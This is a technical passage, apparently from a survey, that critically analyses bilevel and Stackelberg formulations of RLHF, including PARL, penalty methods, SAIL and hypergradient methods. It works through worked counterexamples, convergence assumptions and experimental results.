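The paper's version contains only the ∇² ln π part. In the two-response example without a penalty, with rewards of ln 4 and 0 and a policy that gives response a with probability 0.8, the correct second derivative is −0.133 and the paper's formula gives −0.177. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the correct value unchanged, as it should, but changes the formula's value to −1.777. The missing part is bounded under the paper's other assumptions, so it could probably be added without changing the form of the theorem.

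### The convergence theorem

The algorithm, A-PARL, alternates between the levels. In round t it takes K policy-gradient steps under the current reward, treats the resulting policy as if it were optimal, and then takes one step on ν along the approximate hypergradient. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that after T rounds

(1/T) · Σₜ ‖∇G(νₜ, θ\*(νₜ))‖² ≤ C/T

where C combines the initial distance from the best value of G with constants from the assumptions. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on the average squared gradient is 100 times smaller, so the typical size of the gradient falls about tenfold.

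The proof has to bound the error from stopping the lower level after K steps. This error affects both the formula for the gradient and the distribution of the trajectories, and the second effect is the new difficulty in this kind of problem. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the distance between the two trajectory distributions is at most proportional to the length of a trajectory times ‖θ\* − θᴷ‖, where θᴷ is the policy after K steps, and that ‖θ\* − θᴷ‖ shrinks geometrically with K. Since G is generally not concave, the theorem guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, which can happen at a local optimum or at a point that is not an optimum.

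In the 1/T rate, T counts only reward updates. The proof uses K = t + 1 policy steps in round t, counting rounds from zero, so a run with 1,000 reward updates needs 500,500 policy updates. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, mixed derivatives and Hessians. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that only sampled estimates are available in practice, and they expect standard techniques to extend the analysis to that case. Until someone does so, the 1/T rate does not establish how many trajectories or human comparisons are enough, and the paper's description of it as a "sample complexity" bound is misleading.

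Several of the assumptions are routine. Rewards are bounded, and the policy and its derivatives change smoothly with θ. The demanding assumptions concern the lower level, which must have a unique optimum and satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. For a maximisation problem this condition is

‖∇_θ F‖² ≥ (μ/2) · (F_max − F)

for some constant μ > 0. It means that the gradient can be small only when the policy is nearly optimal, which is why gradient steps converge quickly. Chakraborty and colleagues also require every eigenvalue of the Hessian to stay a fixed distance from zero, since otherwise its inverse could be arbitrarily large.

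### Whether the lower level has an optimum

According to Chakraborty and colleagues, softmax policies satisfy these assumptions. A softmax policy gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of a score, and with two responses q = σ(θ), where θ is the difference between the scores. The paper's lower level has no KL penalty or other regularisation, so apart from a constant the objective is g · q. Its derivative with respect to θ is

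g · q(1 − q)

If g > 0, this is positive for every finite θ. The policy can always improve by slightly raising the probability of a, and it approaches the maximum only as θ goes to infinity. So there is no finite θ\*(ν), and the equation ∇_θ F = 0, on which the implicit differentiation depends, has no solution.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition fails for the same reason. In this example, the squared gradient divided by the distance from the maximum is g · q²(1 − q). With g = ln 4, this is 0.173 when the policy gives answer *a* with probability 0.5, 0.014 at 0.99 and 0.0014 at 0.999. It goes to zero as the policy improves, so no positive μ works for all θ, although Chakraborty and colleagues cite a 2020 result on softmax policies in support of the condition. The second derivative, g · q(1 − q)(1 − 2q), also goes to zero as the policy improves, and is exactly zero at q = ½.

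Limiting θ to a bounded range would restore a positive μ, but the best policy would then be at the edge of the range, where the gradient isn't zero, so the implicit differentiation would still fail. Uniqueness is also a problem if a softmax policy has a separate score for every action, because adding the same number to all the scores doesn't change the policy. The Hessian then always has a zero eigenvalue and can't be inverted.

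Dropping the parameters and working with the exact optimal policy doesn't help. In the example, this policy always answers a when g > 0 and always answers b when g < 0. Its derivative with respect to the reward is zero everywhere except at g = 0, where the policy jumps and the derivative doesn't exist.

A KL penalty or an entropy bonus solves the main problem. With the penalty, the two-response optimum is θ\* = g/β, which is finite, unique and smooth in g. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition then holds on any bounded range of θ that contains this point. Later work has moved in this direction. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) adds an entropy bonus to the lower level and assumes only that the method can follow one locally well-defined optimum as the reward changes.

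### The robot experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL on simulated robots. The main results cover three tasks. In Walker, a two-legged robot has to move forward quickly without falling. In DoorOpen and ButtonPress, a robot arm has to open a door or press a button whose position varies. Each curve averages five runs with different random seeds. The baselines were PEBBLE, a 2021 method for learning from preferences that begins with unsupervised exploration, and PEBBLE with SURF, a 2022 addition that also learns from unlabelled and altered clips. An agent trained on the true reward served as an upper reference.

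A-PARL achieved a higher true reward than the baselines on these tasks and came close to the reference agent. It needed up to 63% fewer samples. Chakraborty and colleagues also examined the agents' behaviour, since a high score can come from exploiting a faulty reward. After 500,000 environment steps, the robot trained with A-PARL opened the door, while the one trained with PEBBLE was stuck.

In their most general version, the simulated teachers follow a Bradley–Terry model but weight the later steps of a clip more heavily, whereas the reward model sums all steps with equal weight. The reward model could therefore be slightly misspecified even in these experiments. Real annotators would differ from it in ways that no experimenter designed. The 2026 hypergradient paper also uses a scripted teacher, which always chooses the clip with the higher true reward, and allows 500 queries per run.

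All the methods used the same learning rate and similar settings, so PEBBLE is a reasonable comparison for the effect of the new gradient. The comparison with SURF is less clear because Chakraborty and colleagues limited the amount of altered data SURF could use, and they say that more or better data could improve its performance significantly.

The experiments also differ from the theory in two ways. The team used first-order approximations to the hypergradient, which avoid the inverse Hessian, and trained the policies with soft actor-critic. This algorithm rewards varied behaviour as well as high reward, which gave the policies the kind of regularisation that the formulation lacks. The results are good evidence that this implementation learned faster than PEBBLE on a few tasks in 2023, but much weaker evidence for the bilevel objective, because the team neither solved that problem exactly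 nor measured how close the learned rewards came to its solution.

### What the objective favours

The question that remains is whether a developer who could solve the bilevel problem exactly would want the solution. The following calculation is an original test of this, not one from *PARL* or the papers that build on it. For any pair, let p be the true share of people who prefer the first trajectory and P the share that the reward model predicts. The expected log-likelihood of a person's answer is

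p ln P + (1 − p) ln(1 − P) = − H(p) − KL(p ‖ P)

where H(p) = − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the answer. Entropy is highest, at ln 2 ≈ 0.693, when people are evenly divided, and it is zero when they all agree. Averaging over the pairs that the policy produces gives

G = − (average entropy of people's answers) − (average error of the fit)

When the data are fixed, the reward model can't change the entropy, so maximising the likelihood only reduces the error. In the bilevel problem, the reward model also determines which pairs people see. G can then increase because the reward model fits better or because it leads the policy to produce pairs on which people's answers are easier to predict, but G doesn't measure whether the responses are good.

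The objective as stated has no penalty at the lower level, which makes it useless in the two-response example. The optimal policy gives the same answer every time, so both responses in each pair are identical and the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. G is then −0.693 for every reward gap, including gaps with the wrong sign. The calculation therefore adds the KL penalty, which gives the objective that Ding and colleagues use.

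As before, 80% of people prefer a, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1, so the correct gap is ln 4 ≈ 1.386 and the policy for that gap answers a 80% of the time. Suppose that the Bradley–Terry model is true, the data are unlimited, both responses come independently from the policy, and a comparison of two identical responses counts as a coin toss. The two responses then differ in 32% of comparisons, and

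G = 0.68 × (−0.6931) + 0.32 × (−0.5004) = −0.6315

A gap of 0.95 is wrong, because it predicts that only 72% of people prefer a, but it scores higher than the correct gap, at −0.6223. With this gap, the policy answers a 72% of the time, so the responses differ in 40% of comparisons. People's answers to these comparisons are easier to predict than a coin toss, so the average entropy falls from 0.6315 to 0.6156, while the error of the fit rises only from zero to 0.0067.

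This happens because the gradient at the correct gap is not zero. The fitting gradient is zero there, since no change to the reward would improve predictions on the present data, but the sampling gradient is −0.037. An algorithm that follows the full hypergradient will therefore move away from the correct gap and settle at a gap of about 0.953. The convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns points where the gradient of G is zero. In the terms of performative prediction, the correct gap is stable but not optimal. The standard loop, which omits the sampling gradient, would stay at the correct gap once it got there.

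The size of the distortion depends on the penalty weight:

| β | Reward gap that maximises G (true gap 1.39) | Policy's probability of a with that gap | Probability of a with the true gap | Loss on the KL-penalised true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 65% | 67% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 72% | 80% | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 77% | 94% | 0.077 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 82% | over 99.99% | 0.209 |

The harm is slight at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the reward model with the best score predicts that only 54% of people prefer a. A weak penalty makes the policy sensitive to small changes in reward, so a smaller reward gap greatly increases the share of pairs with two different responses.

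No sensible developer would ask people to compare a response with itself, but discarding identical pairs is only enough to fix the problem when there are two responses. Every comparison is then between a and b, and the correct gap is optimal. With three responses, the problem can remain. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and about 94% prefer A to C. With β = 1, a uniform reference policy and only pairs of different responses, the true rewards give a loss (minus G) of 0.448 per comparison. Giving B an extremely low reward, while keeping the correct gap between A and C, lowers the loss towards 0.224, because nearly all comparisons are then between A and C, on which people agree most. The resulting policy answers C about 6% of the time and almost never answers B, although 80% of people prefer B to C.

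This example has no misspecification, noise or missing data, so ordinary reward fitting would recover the true reward. The sampling gradient prevents the bilevel problem from doing so.

### Two defences of the sampling gradient

Ding and colleagues also separate the gradient into a fitting part and a sampling part, and *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) does the same for rankings of several responses. Ding and colleagues consider the sampling part an advantage because, they say, it favours pairs that are "as diverse as possible" and so makes exploration efficient. In the two-response example, the sampling gradient does produce more pairs of different responses. This could be valuable when data is limited. At β = 0.1, the policy for the true reward would produce a pair of different responses only about once in 500,000 comparisons, so the developer would learn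 almost nothing more about the gap.

But in the three-response example, the sampling gradient reduces variety by removing a response from the data. In general, it favours predictable answers, and greater variety is sometimes a means to that. It also doesn't fade as the developer learns more, since it is still −0.037 with unlimited data. In these examples, the exact maximiser of Ding and colleagues' objective isn't the ground truth, although they list convergence to the ground truth among their contributions. A developer who wants more varied comparisons can collect them with a separate exploratory policy, without making the reward model less accurate.

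The other defence draws on performative prediction, where Miller and colleagues prefer optimal points to stable ones because they want to minimise the loss that a decision-maker experiences. This makes sense when the decision-maker's goal is accurate prediction. A forecaster who is paid for accuracy gains if the forecast makes events more predictable. In RLHF, though, the developer wants good responses, and predicts comparisons only as a means to that end. Wolf and colleagues argue that stable points are attractive in iterative RLHF because a policy would not over-optimise a stable reward model.

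Casper and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a learner changing its own future data. In the standard loop this shift is a side effect of training, but the bilevel objective gives the reward model a direct incentive to cause it.

When the Bradley–Terry model is false, there is no true reward to recover, and the bilevel solution may not even be a sensible compromise. In the earlier population of three groups, minimising the prediction loss meant suppressing the largest group's favourite response. The solution may be acceptable in other cases, but the objective gives no reason to expect this.

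### Choosing a different upper-level objective

The best defence of *PARL* is that the fault lies in the RLHF special case, not the general framework. The evaluation U can be any measure of the trajectories. In the workbench example, U is the energy the arm uses, which the designer can't reduce by making someone's opinions easier to predict.

The two-response problem has the right solution if U is the true reward minus the same KL penalty. With β = 1, the best gap is then exactly ln 4 and the score is 0.916. The penalty has to appear at both levels. If the upper level counted only the true reward, a larger gap would always be better, because it would bring the policy closer to choosing response a every time.

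But this version requires the true reward, and RLHF exists because nobody can write that down. Developers can instead use the share of people who prefer the policy's response to one from the reference policy, which they can estimate from new comparisons without relying on the reward model. In the example, this share is 0.35 + 0.3q, and the best gap after subtracting the KL penalty with β = 1 is 0.3. A reward model with that gap predicts that 57% of people prefer a, when the true figure is 80%. This mismatch isn't an error, because the upper level now selects the reward that makes the lower level produce the policy with the best result, whether or not that reward predicts preferences accurately.

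With an independent evaluation, the bilevel problem has a well-defined target, but the reward model becomes a way of steering the policy rather than an estimate of what people value. A developer who can measure the target directly may not need a reward model, because they could train the policy on the measured win rate and leave out the lower level. The bilevel form is most useful when the designer can influence the policy only through its reward, as a government influences households through taxes. In RLHF, the same developer usually trains both models and so can change the policy directly.

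## Methods for solving the bilevel problem

Several groups have tried to solve Chakraborty and colleagues' version of the bilevel problem, which puts the prediction of human comparisons at the upper level. Computing the exact hypergradient is impractical for a large model because it requires the inverse Hessian and a policy that is already optimal for the current reward. A developer would have to finish a reinforcement-learning run before each small change to the reward model.

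### Penalising policies that are not optimal

In *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, Shen, Yang and Chen replace the lower-level constraint with a cost. Let x be the parameters of the reward, y the policy, and f(x, y) the quantity to minimise, which for RLHF is minus the log-likelihood of people's comparisons. They solve

minimise f(x, y) + λ · p(x, y) over x and y together

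The function p is zero when the policy y is optimal for the reward x and positive otherwise. Since x and y are now separate variables, solving the problem doesn't require computing how the optimal policy changes with the reward. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty for a suboptimal policy and is separate from the KL weight β.

Shen and colleagues offer two choices of p. The value penalty is the policy's shortfall in expected total reward:

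p(x, y) = V_max(x) − V(x, y)

The Bellman penalty instead measures how much worse the policy's choice in each state is than the best choice, assuming the agent acts optimally from then on. When the task has a single step, as in answering a prompt, the two penalties are identical. If the lower level also has a KL penalty, both equal β · KL(π ‖ π\*), where π\* is the optimal policy for the current reward.

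The gradient of the value penalty with respect to the reward parameters needs only first derivatives:

∇ₓp = E_π\*[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The first average is over trajectories from the optimal policy and the second is over trajectories from the current one. The change in π\* drops out because a small change to an optimal policy has no first-order effect on the value it maximises. The algorithm therefore avoids the Hessian, but it still has to find π\* approximately. In each round it uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy until that policy is nearly optimal for the current reward, estimates the gradient from it, and then takes one step on x and y.

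The penalised problem has almost the same solutions as the original if λ is large enough. Suppose that f always lies between −C/2 and C/2. With the value penalty and λ ≥ C/δ, the best pair (x, y) for the penalised problem also solves a relaxed bilevel problem, in which the policy may fall short of the optimal value by up to δ. With the Bellman penalty, λ ≥ L/√(τδ) is enough, where L is an upper bound on how fast f changes with the policy and τ is the weight on the lower level's regularisation. Making δ 100 times smaller thus raises the bound on λ by a factor of 100 with the value penalty but only 10 with the Bellman penalty.

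The table shows what λ does in the 80/20 example with β = 1.

| λ | Reward gap | Policy's probability of a | Optimal probability for that gap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.185 | 60% | 77% | 0.066 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 70% | 73% | 0.0022 |
| 10 | 0.958 | 72.0% | 72.3% | 0.00002 |
| Exact bilevel solution | 0.953 | 72% | 72% | 0 |

A small λ gives a reward gap closer to the true one, ln 4 ≈ 1.386, but a policy that is far from optimal for that reward. The algorithm can then get more pairs of different responses by changing the policy alone, so it distorts the reward less. A large λ forces the policy to be close to optimal for the reward, which solves the bilevel problem more accurately but brings back the bias in its objective and moves the learned reward further from the true one.

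A large λ also slows training, because the largest safe step size shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Shen and colleagues prove that about λ/ε rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, bring the average squared gradient of the penalised objective below ε. This guarantees a nearly stationary point, which may not be optimal. They also extend the method to a lower level in which two players compete. The penalty is then the sum of what each player could gain by changing only their own strategy, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

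The RLHF simulation for the penalty method follows the Atari set-up of Christiano and colleagues (2017), in which the clip with the higher game score is labelled as the better one in each pair. On Seaquest, the penalty method and the 2017 method reached similar final scores, but the 2017 method was less stable. On BeamRider and MsPacman, the penalty method scored higher than the 2017 method and about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

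### Eliminating the lower level with a formula

For language models, the lower level has the exact solution that DPO uses to write the reward in terms of the policy. Shen and colleagues point out in a remark that making this substitution in the upper level gives almost the same loss as DPO. Ding and colleagues build their method, SAIL, on it. Write

F_θ = ln σ( β ln[ π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β ln[ π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

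for the log-probability that the policy's implied rewards give to the observed choice of y_w over y_l. The bilevel problem becomes a single maximisation over the policy's parameters θ:

J(θ) = E[ F_θ ], with both responses drawn from π_θ

DPO maximises the average of the same F_θ over a fixed set of comparisons. The objectives differ only in where the responses come from, but this changes the gradient. For SAIL, the product rule gives

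∇J = E[ ∇F_θ ] + E[ F_θ · ( ∇ln π_θ(y_w | x) + ∇ln π_θ(y_l | x) ) ]

The average of ∇F_θ is the usual DPO gradient, computed on fresh responses. The other term is the sampling gradient in a new form that needs no Hessian, because the policy's parameters now describe both the policy and the reward.

The objective still rewards easily predicted comparisons, since the substitution only changes the variables. F_θ is always negative and is closest to zero when the implied rewards predict people's choices well, so the sampling term moves probability away from pairs that were predicted poorly. In the two-response example with β = 1, DPO fits a policy that gives response *a* 80% of the time, while the exact maximiser of J(θ) gives it 72% of the time. Ding and colleagues claim provable convergence to the ground truth, but their paper contains no theorem to support this.

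SAIL can also work without new human labels by using the policy's implied rewards to generate some preferences and mixing these with the preferences in the original data. If the implied rewards generated all the preferences, J would equal minus the average entropy of the policy's own predictions, and the policy could raise J by becoming more confident about any answer, right or wrong. In practice, Ding and colleagues limit comparisons involving newly generated responses to 30% of the total.

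The experiments tested three sources of extra comparisons. The first experiment used Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Later experiments applied the best settings to Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion) with the larger UltraFeedback dataset. GPT-4 judged the models' answers against the preferred responses in the data.

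| Source of extra comparisons | Win-rate gain over DPO, Qwen1.5 | Extra training time over DPO, Qwen1.5 | Win rate, Phi-3 (DPO 34.2%) | Win rate, Llama-3 (DPO 39.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's responses, policy's labels | 3.9% | 12% | 40.9% | 36.4% |
| Policy's responses, policy's labels | 11.6% | 86% | 46.7% | 50.4% |
| Policy's responses, reward model's labels | 11.4% | 189% | 42.3% | 47.2% |

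An overhead of 189% means training takes almost three times as long, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's "minimal computational overhead". Results were mixed on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 Turbo scores out of ten. Llama-3 scored 8.05 with DPO and 8.61 with the reward model's labels, but on Phi-3 two of the three versions scored below DPO's 8.44. As expected, the version with the reward model's labels also did best when that same reward model scored the answers.

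These gains don't show that the bilevel objective helped. The two strongest versions differ from DPO by adding a sampling gradient and by training on fresh responses, and the fresh responses alone could explain much of the improvement. Iterative DPO would be the natural comparison because it also uses fresh responses but has no sampling gradient. Ding and colleagues chose not to focus on it because of the compute it requires.

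The example code in the appendix also does not match the formula. The formula multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by F_θ, which is negative, so it lowers the probability of both responses. The code instead multiplies the gradient by F_θ divided by the response's log-probability. Because the log-probability is also negative, the ratio is positive and the code raises both probabilities. If the experiments used this code, the improvement did not come from the paper's sampling gradient.

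### A hypergradient without second derivatives

The substitution in SAIL works because a language model's task has one step. In a task with many steps, the policy's log-probabilities give something slightly different from the reward. With an entropy bonus of weight τ at the lower level, the optimal policy satisfies

ln π\*(a | s) = [ Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) ] / τ

Here V\*(s) is the best expected total from state s, counting the entropy bonus, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected total after taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. Yang, Gao and Yuan use this relation in *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity*. Differentiating it with respect to the reward parameters gives the derivative of the optimal policy, which is exactly what the inverse Hessian was for:

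∇ln π\*(a | s) = [ ∇Q\*(s, a) − ∇V\*(s) ] / τ

Both gradients on the right are averages that an agent can estimate by acting. ∇Q\*(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of ∇r along a trajectory that starts with action a in state s and then follows π\*, and ∇V\*(s) is the same without fixing the first action. If ℓ is the loss on a comparison, the hypergradient is

E[ ∇ℓ ] + (1/τ) · E[ ℓ · Σ( ∇Q\* − ∇V\* ) ]

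where the inner sum is over the steps of both trajectories.

With a single step and a KL penalty, the derivative of ln π\*(y) is the reward gradient for y minus the average reward gradient over the policy's responses, all divided by β. In the two-response example, the derivatives of ln π\* with respect to the reward gap are 0.2 for a and −0.8 for b at the correct gap. Averaging over the possible pairs gives a sampling gradient of −0.037 for the log-likelihood, the same value as before. So the method estimates the right quantity for the bilevel objective but, like that objective, moves the learned reward away from the correct one.

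Yang and colleagues prove that the average squared hypergradient shrinks in proportion to 1/K over K reward updates. This matches the rate in *PARL* without assuming that the lower level satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition or has an invertible Hessian. The proof requires an entropy bonus, smooth rewards, a finite number of states and actions, and a policy with a separate probability for each action in each state. When the algorithm estimates everything from sampled trajectories, it needs about ε^(−3.5) samples to bring the average squared hypergradient below ε.

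The experiments used neural networks instead of the table of probabilities. Every preference-based method received 3,000 pairs of trajectories. The results below are average true rewards over five runs. HPGD is another bilevel method from 2024.

| Task | Yang and colleagues | Penalty method | HPGD | 2017 method | Agent with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 8,460 | 6,798 | 7,504 | 6,125 | 9,780 |
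| Seaquest | 747 | 651 | 728 | 562 | 891 |
| SpaceInvaders | 596 | 554 | 602 | 484 | 784 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,284 | 4,023 | 3,976 | 3,467 | 5,770 |
| Walker2d | 2,996 | 2,258 | 2,488 | 2,389 | 4,553 |
| Hopper | 2,812 | 2,799 | 2,803 | 2,456 | 2,208 |

The new method beat the 2017 one on all six tasks. Its lead over the other bilevel methods was often small compared with the variation between runs, and HPGD scored slightly higher on SpaceInvaders. Yang and colleagues say their method performed on a par with the agent that had the true reward, which overstates the results on tasks like Walker2d.

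On BeamRider, Yang and colleagues found that the reward model from the 2017 method predicted preferences with about 85% accuracy, while the one from their new method stayed around 54%, barely better than guessing. They explain that the sampling gradient favors rewards that lead to a better policy, which makes the reward model match preferences less well. But the upper level of their problem measures only how well the reward model predicts preferences, so a model this inaccurate can hardly be a good solution. Clips from a skilled policy may be harder to tell apart, which would make the two accuracies less comparable. Even so, the new method's high scores probably come from a side effect of the training rule, such as better exploration, and not from solving the bilevel problem well. The run also gives no sign that the policy was producing easily predicted comparisons, as the exact objective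 would encourage.

### Convergence with neural networks, and how much data it takes

*On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* aims for a convergence guarantee that covers the neural networks used in practice. It criticises DPO and SAIL for deriving their formulas as if the policy were a table of probabilities. The criticism is only partly fair to SAIL. Any policy that a network can represent is exactly optimal for the reward β ln(π/π_ref), so the substitution remains valid if the developer considers only rewards of this form. However, with a neural network, gradient steps are no longer guaranteed to find the best θ.

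The proposed algorithm uses a value penalty again. Correcting a sign in the paper, the penalised objective for a reward ν and policy θ is

G(ν, θ) − [ J_max(ν) − J(ν, θ) ] / σ

where J is expected total reward and 1/σ plays the part of λ. The gradient requires two policies, one that maximises J and one that maximises J + σG, but no second derivatives.

The theorem bounds the gap between the best value of the bilevel objective Φ and the value the algorithm reaches. Getting the square of this gap below ε takes about ε^(−7/2) samples, so halving the gap takes about 2⁷ = 128 times as many. Most of these samples are steps in the environment. The number of human comparisons grows as ε^(−5/2), or 32-fold for each halving of the gap. The bound also contains errors that more samples can't reduce, because they depend on how well the networks can represent the policy and its value. One of these errors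 shrinks only with the sixth root of the network's width.

The guarantee is global because of an assumption called weak gradient domination:

√μ · (Φ_max − Φ(ν)) ≤ ‖∇Φ(ν)‖

for some μ > 0. It means that the gradient can be small only where the objective is nearly at its best, which rules out poor local optima. Unfortunately, the KL-penalised two-response example violates it. With β = 1 and the log-likelihood as the upper level, the gradient is zero at the best gap, 0.953, but also at a gap of about −1.82, where the objective is near its worst. If the reward model starts below −1.82, following the exact gradient makes it ever more confident that b is the better response. Ordinary reward fitting on a fixed set of comparisons between a and b would recover from the same start.

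The upper-level objective in *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* is flawed because it averages the predicted probability of the observed choices rather than its logarithm. On fixed data from the 80/20 example, this average is highest when the reward model predicts that everyone prefers a. If the data come from the policy and β = 1, it is highest at a reward gap of about 1.32, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer a. Replacing the average with a log-likelihood would fix this without obviously damaging the proof, which would still depend on the assumption about gradients. The paper has no experiments.

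Other work has tried to reduce the number of samples needed. In *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025) obtain a bound of order ε^(−3) for continuous states and actions. Their algorithm avoids Hessians, but their proof relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. They present the bound as the first for bilevel reinforcement learning, though Yang and colleagues claim the same for theirs. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* reduces the order to ε^(−2), using about 1/ε reward updates. Several error terms in its proof grow in proportion to 1/τ, so weaker regularisation makes the hypergradient harder to estimate. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only first derivatives and needs on the order of ε^(−2) samples to bring the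 expected squared upper-level gradient to order ε.

These results cannot all be ranked by their exponents, because their assumptions differ and a small squared gradient is a much weaker guarantee than a small gap from the global optimum. The bounds also count simulated steps and human judgements together, although a judgement costs far more.

### Combining demonstrations with preferences

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, have a different reason for using two levels. Standard RLHF uses the human-written demonstrations to train the starting model and then ignores them when it fits the reward. If the preference data are few or noisy, nothing corrects the reward model's mistakes. Their formulation fits one reward function to both kinds of data:

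maximise α · L₁(π_θ) + L₂(r_θ) over θ, where π_θ is the optimal policy for r_θ with a KL penalty

L₁ is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations under the policy, L₂ is the log-likelihood of the comparisons under the reward model, and α ≥ 0 sets their relative weight. Setting α to zero reduces the problem to the two separate steps of single-pass RLHF. The levels interact only because the likelihood of the demonstrations depends directly on the policy rather than on the reward.

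In a one-step task, the derivative of the optimal policy from the previous method gives the gradient of L₁ as well:

∇L₁ = (1/β) · ( average of ∇r over the demonstrations − average of ∇r over the policy's responses )

This raises the reward for human-written text and lowers it for the policy's text until the two are balanced. Because the demonstrations and comparisons are fixed, the reward model can't improve its score by changing which pairs people see. The formulation avoids this fault in *PARL*'s version of RLHF, but it leaves out the policy-dependent data that *PARL* was designed to model.

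Joint fitting assumes that demonstrations and preferences reflect the same reward, which can be false even without noise. Suppose that 80% of people prefer response a, but writers produce it only half the time, perhaps because it takes more effort to write. With α = β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the joint fit treats these as conflicting measurements of one quantity and gives 65%. Li and colleagues report that their method beats RLHF and DPO by large margins on language models and simulated robots, especially when good preference data are limited. Information from demonstrations should help most in that case.

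### How the methods compare

Among the methods that address policy-dependent comparisons, the one tested on the largest model has not been proved to converge, and the only evidence for the one with a global guarantee is theoretical.

| Work | Main assumptions | Derivatives needed | Guarantee | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues (*PARL*) | Lower level has a unique optimum and an invertible Hessian | First and second | Average squared hypergradient falls as 1/T, given exact gradients | Policies for simulated robots |
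| Shen and colleagues | Finite states and actions, regularised lower level | First | Nearly stationary point of the penalised problem in about λ/ε rounds | Atari agents |
| Ding and colleagues | One-step task, KL penalty, Bradley–Terry model | First | None proved | Llama-3, 8 billion parameters |
| Yang and colleagues | Finite states and actions, entropy bonus | First | Average squared hypergradient falls as 1/K | Agents for Atari games and simulated robots |
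| *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* | Weak gradient domination, sufficiently expressive networks | First | Squared gap from the global optimum below ε with about ε^(−7/2) samples, apart from network error | None |

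## Stackelberg games between the policy and the reward model

The bilevel methods for policy-dependent comparisons all put the reward model at the upper level, so its updates account for how the policy will respond. One can instead put the policy at the upper level, so that its updates account for how the reward model will change at the next refit. Game theorists study this choice as a question of who moves first.

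### Leaders and followers

A Stackelberg game has two players who move in turn. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower observes it and plays a best response, a strategy that maximizes the follower's payoff given the leader's choice. The leader therefore faces a bilevel problem, with its own payoff at the upper level and the follower's at the lower. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that any bilevel problem is also a Stackelberg game. If the follower has several best responses, the usual convention is to pick the one the leader prefers.

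The order of moves can change the outcome. Garrido-Merchán gives a game with these payoffs, where the first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row and the second to the player who chooses the column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the row player leads with Top, the column player answers Left and the row player gets 2. If the row player leads with Bottom, the column player answers Right and the row player gets 3, so the row player leads with Bottom. If the column player leads, the row player always answers Top, so the column player chooses Left and the payoffs are 2 and 1. The result is the same if they move at the same time. The row player gains from leading because it can commit to a row that it would otherwise never choose. It does even better if it can commit to a coin toss between the rows. The column player is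 then indifferent, and if it chooses Right, the row player averages 3.5. Garrido-Merchán says that a leader who can't randomise gains nothing here, but in the table such a leader gets 3 instead of 2.

### Who leads in RLHF

In RLHF the players are two training procedures, and a move is a choice of parameters. Chakraborty and colleagues make the reward model the leader, as does Garrido-Merchán, who compares a policy that exploits a faulty reward to a contractor who exploits a badly written contract. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also makes the provider of the reward model the leader.

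Others reverse the order. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes STA-RLHF, a 2024 method by Jacob Makar-Limanov and colleagues, as a nested optimisation in which the language model leads and the reward model follows. It lists a second method from that year, SPAC, which keeps this order but updates both models at a similar pace. Gauthier and colleagues also let the policy lead and call this the natural order. (The sequential game of Pásztor and colleagues is a different matter, since both of its players are policies.)

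Each order corresponds to a different training schedule. The reward model leads if the developer trains the policy almost to its optimum after every small change in the reward. The policy leads if the developer refits the reward model almost to convergence on fresh comparisons after every small change in the policy. If both models take small steps at the same rate, neither leads.

The common practice of training the two models in alternating batches, with one frozen while the other trains, doesn't fit any of these descriptions well. Each model is trained against the latest version of the other, but neither training objective includes the other model's next response. A leader's objective has to include that response, so a model isn't a leader just because it changes slowly.

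The dispute is therefore about which problem developers should solve, and looking at what they do can't settle it. The choice of leader can change the resulting policy even when the two objectives stay the same. Take the 80/20 example with β = 1, a uniform reference policy and unlimited data. When the reward model leads, the policy in the bilevel solution gives response *a* only 72% of the time. When the policy leads, refitting returns the correct reward gap of ln 4 whatever the policy does, as long as it sometimes gives each response. (Comparisons don't determine the average of the two rewards, so suppose the developer fixes it at zero.) The best policy then gives response *a* 80% of the time, which is correct. The policy has no influence over the fitted reward here because the Bradley–Terry model is true, and the cases where it does have influence are harder.

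### The steering gradient

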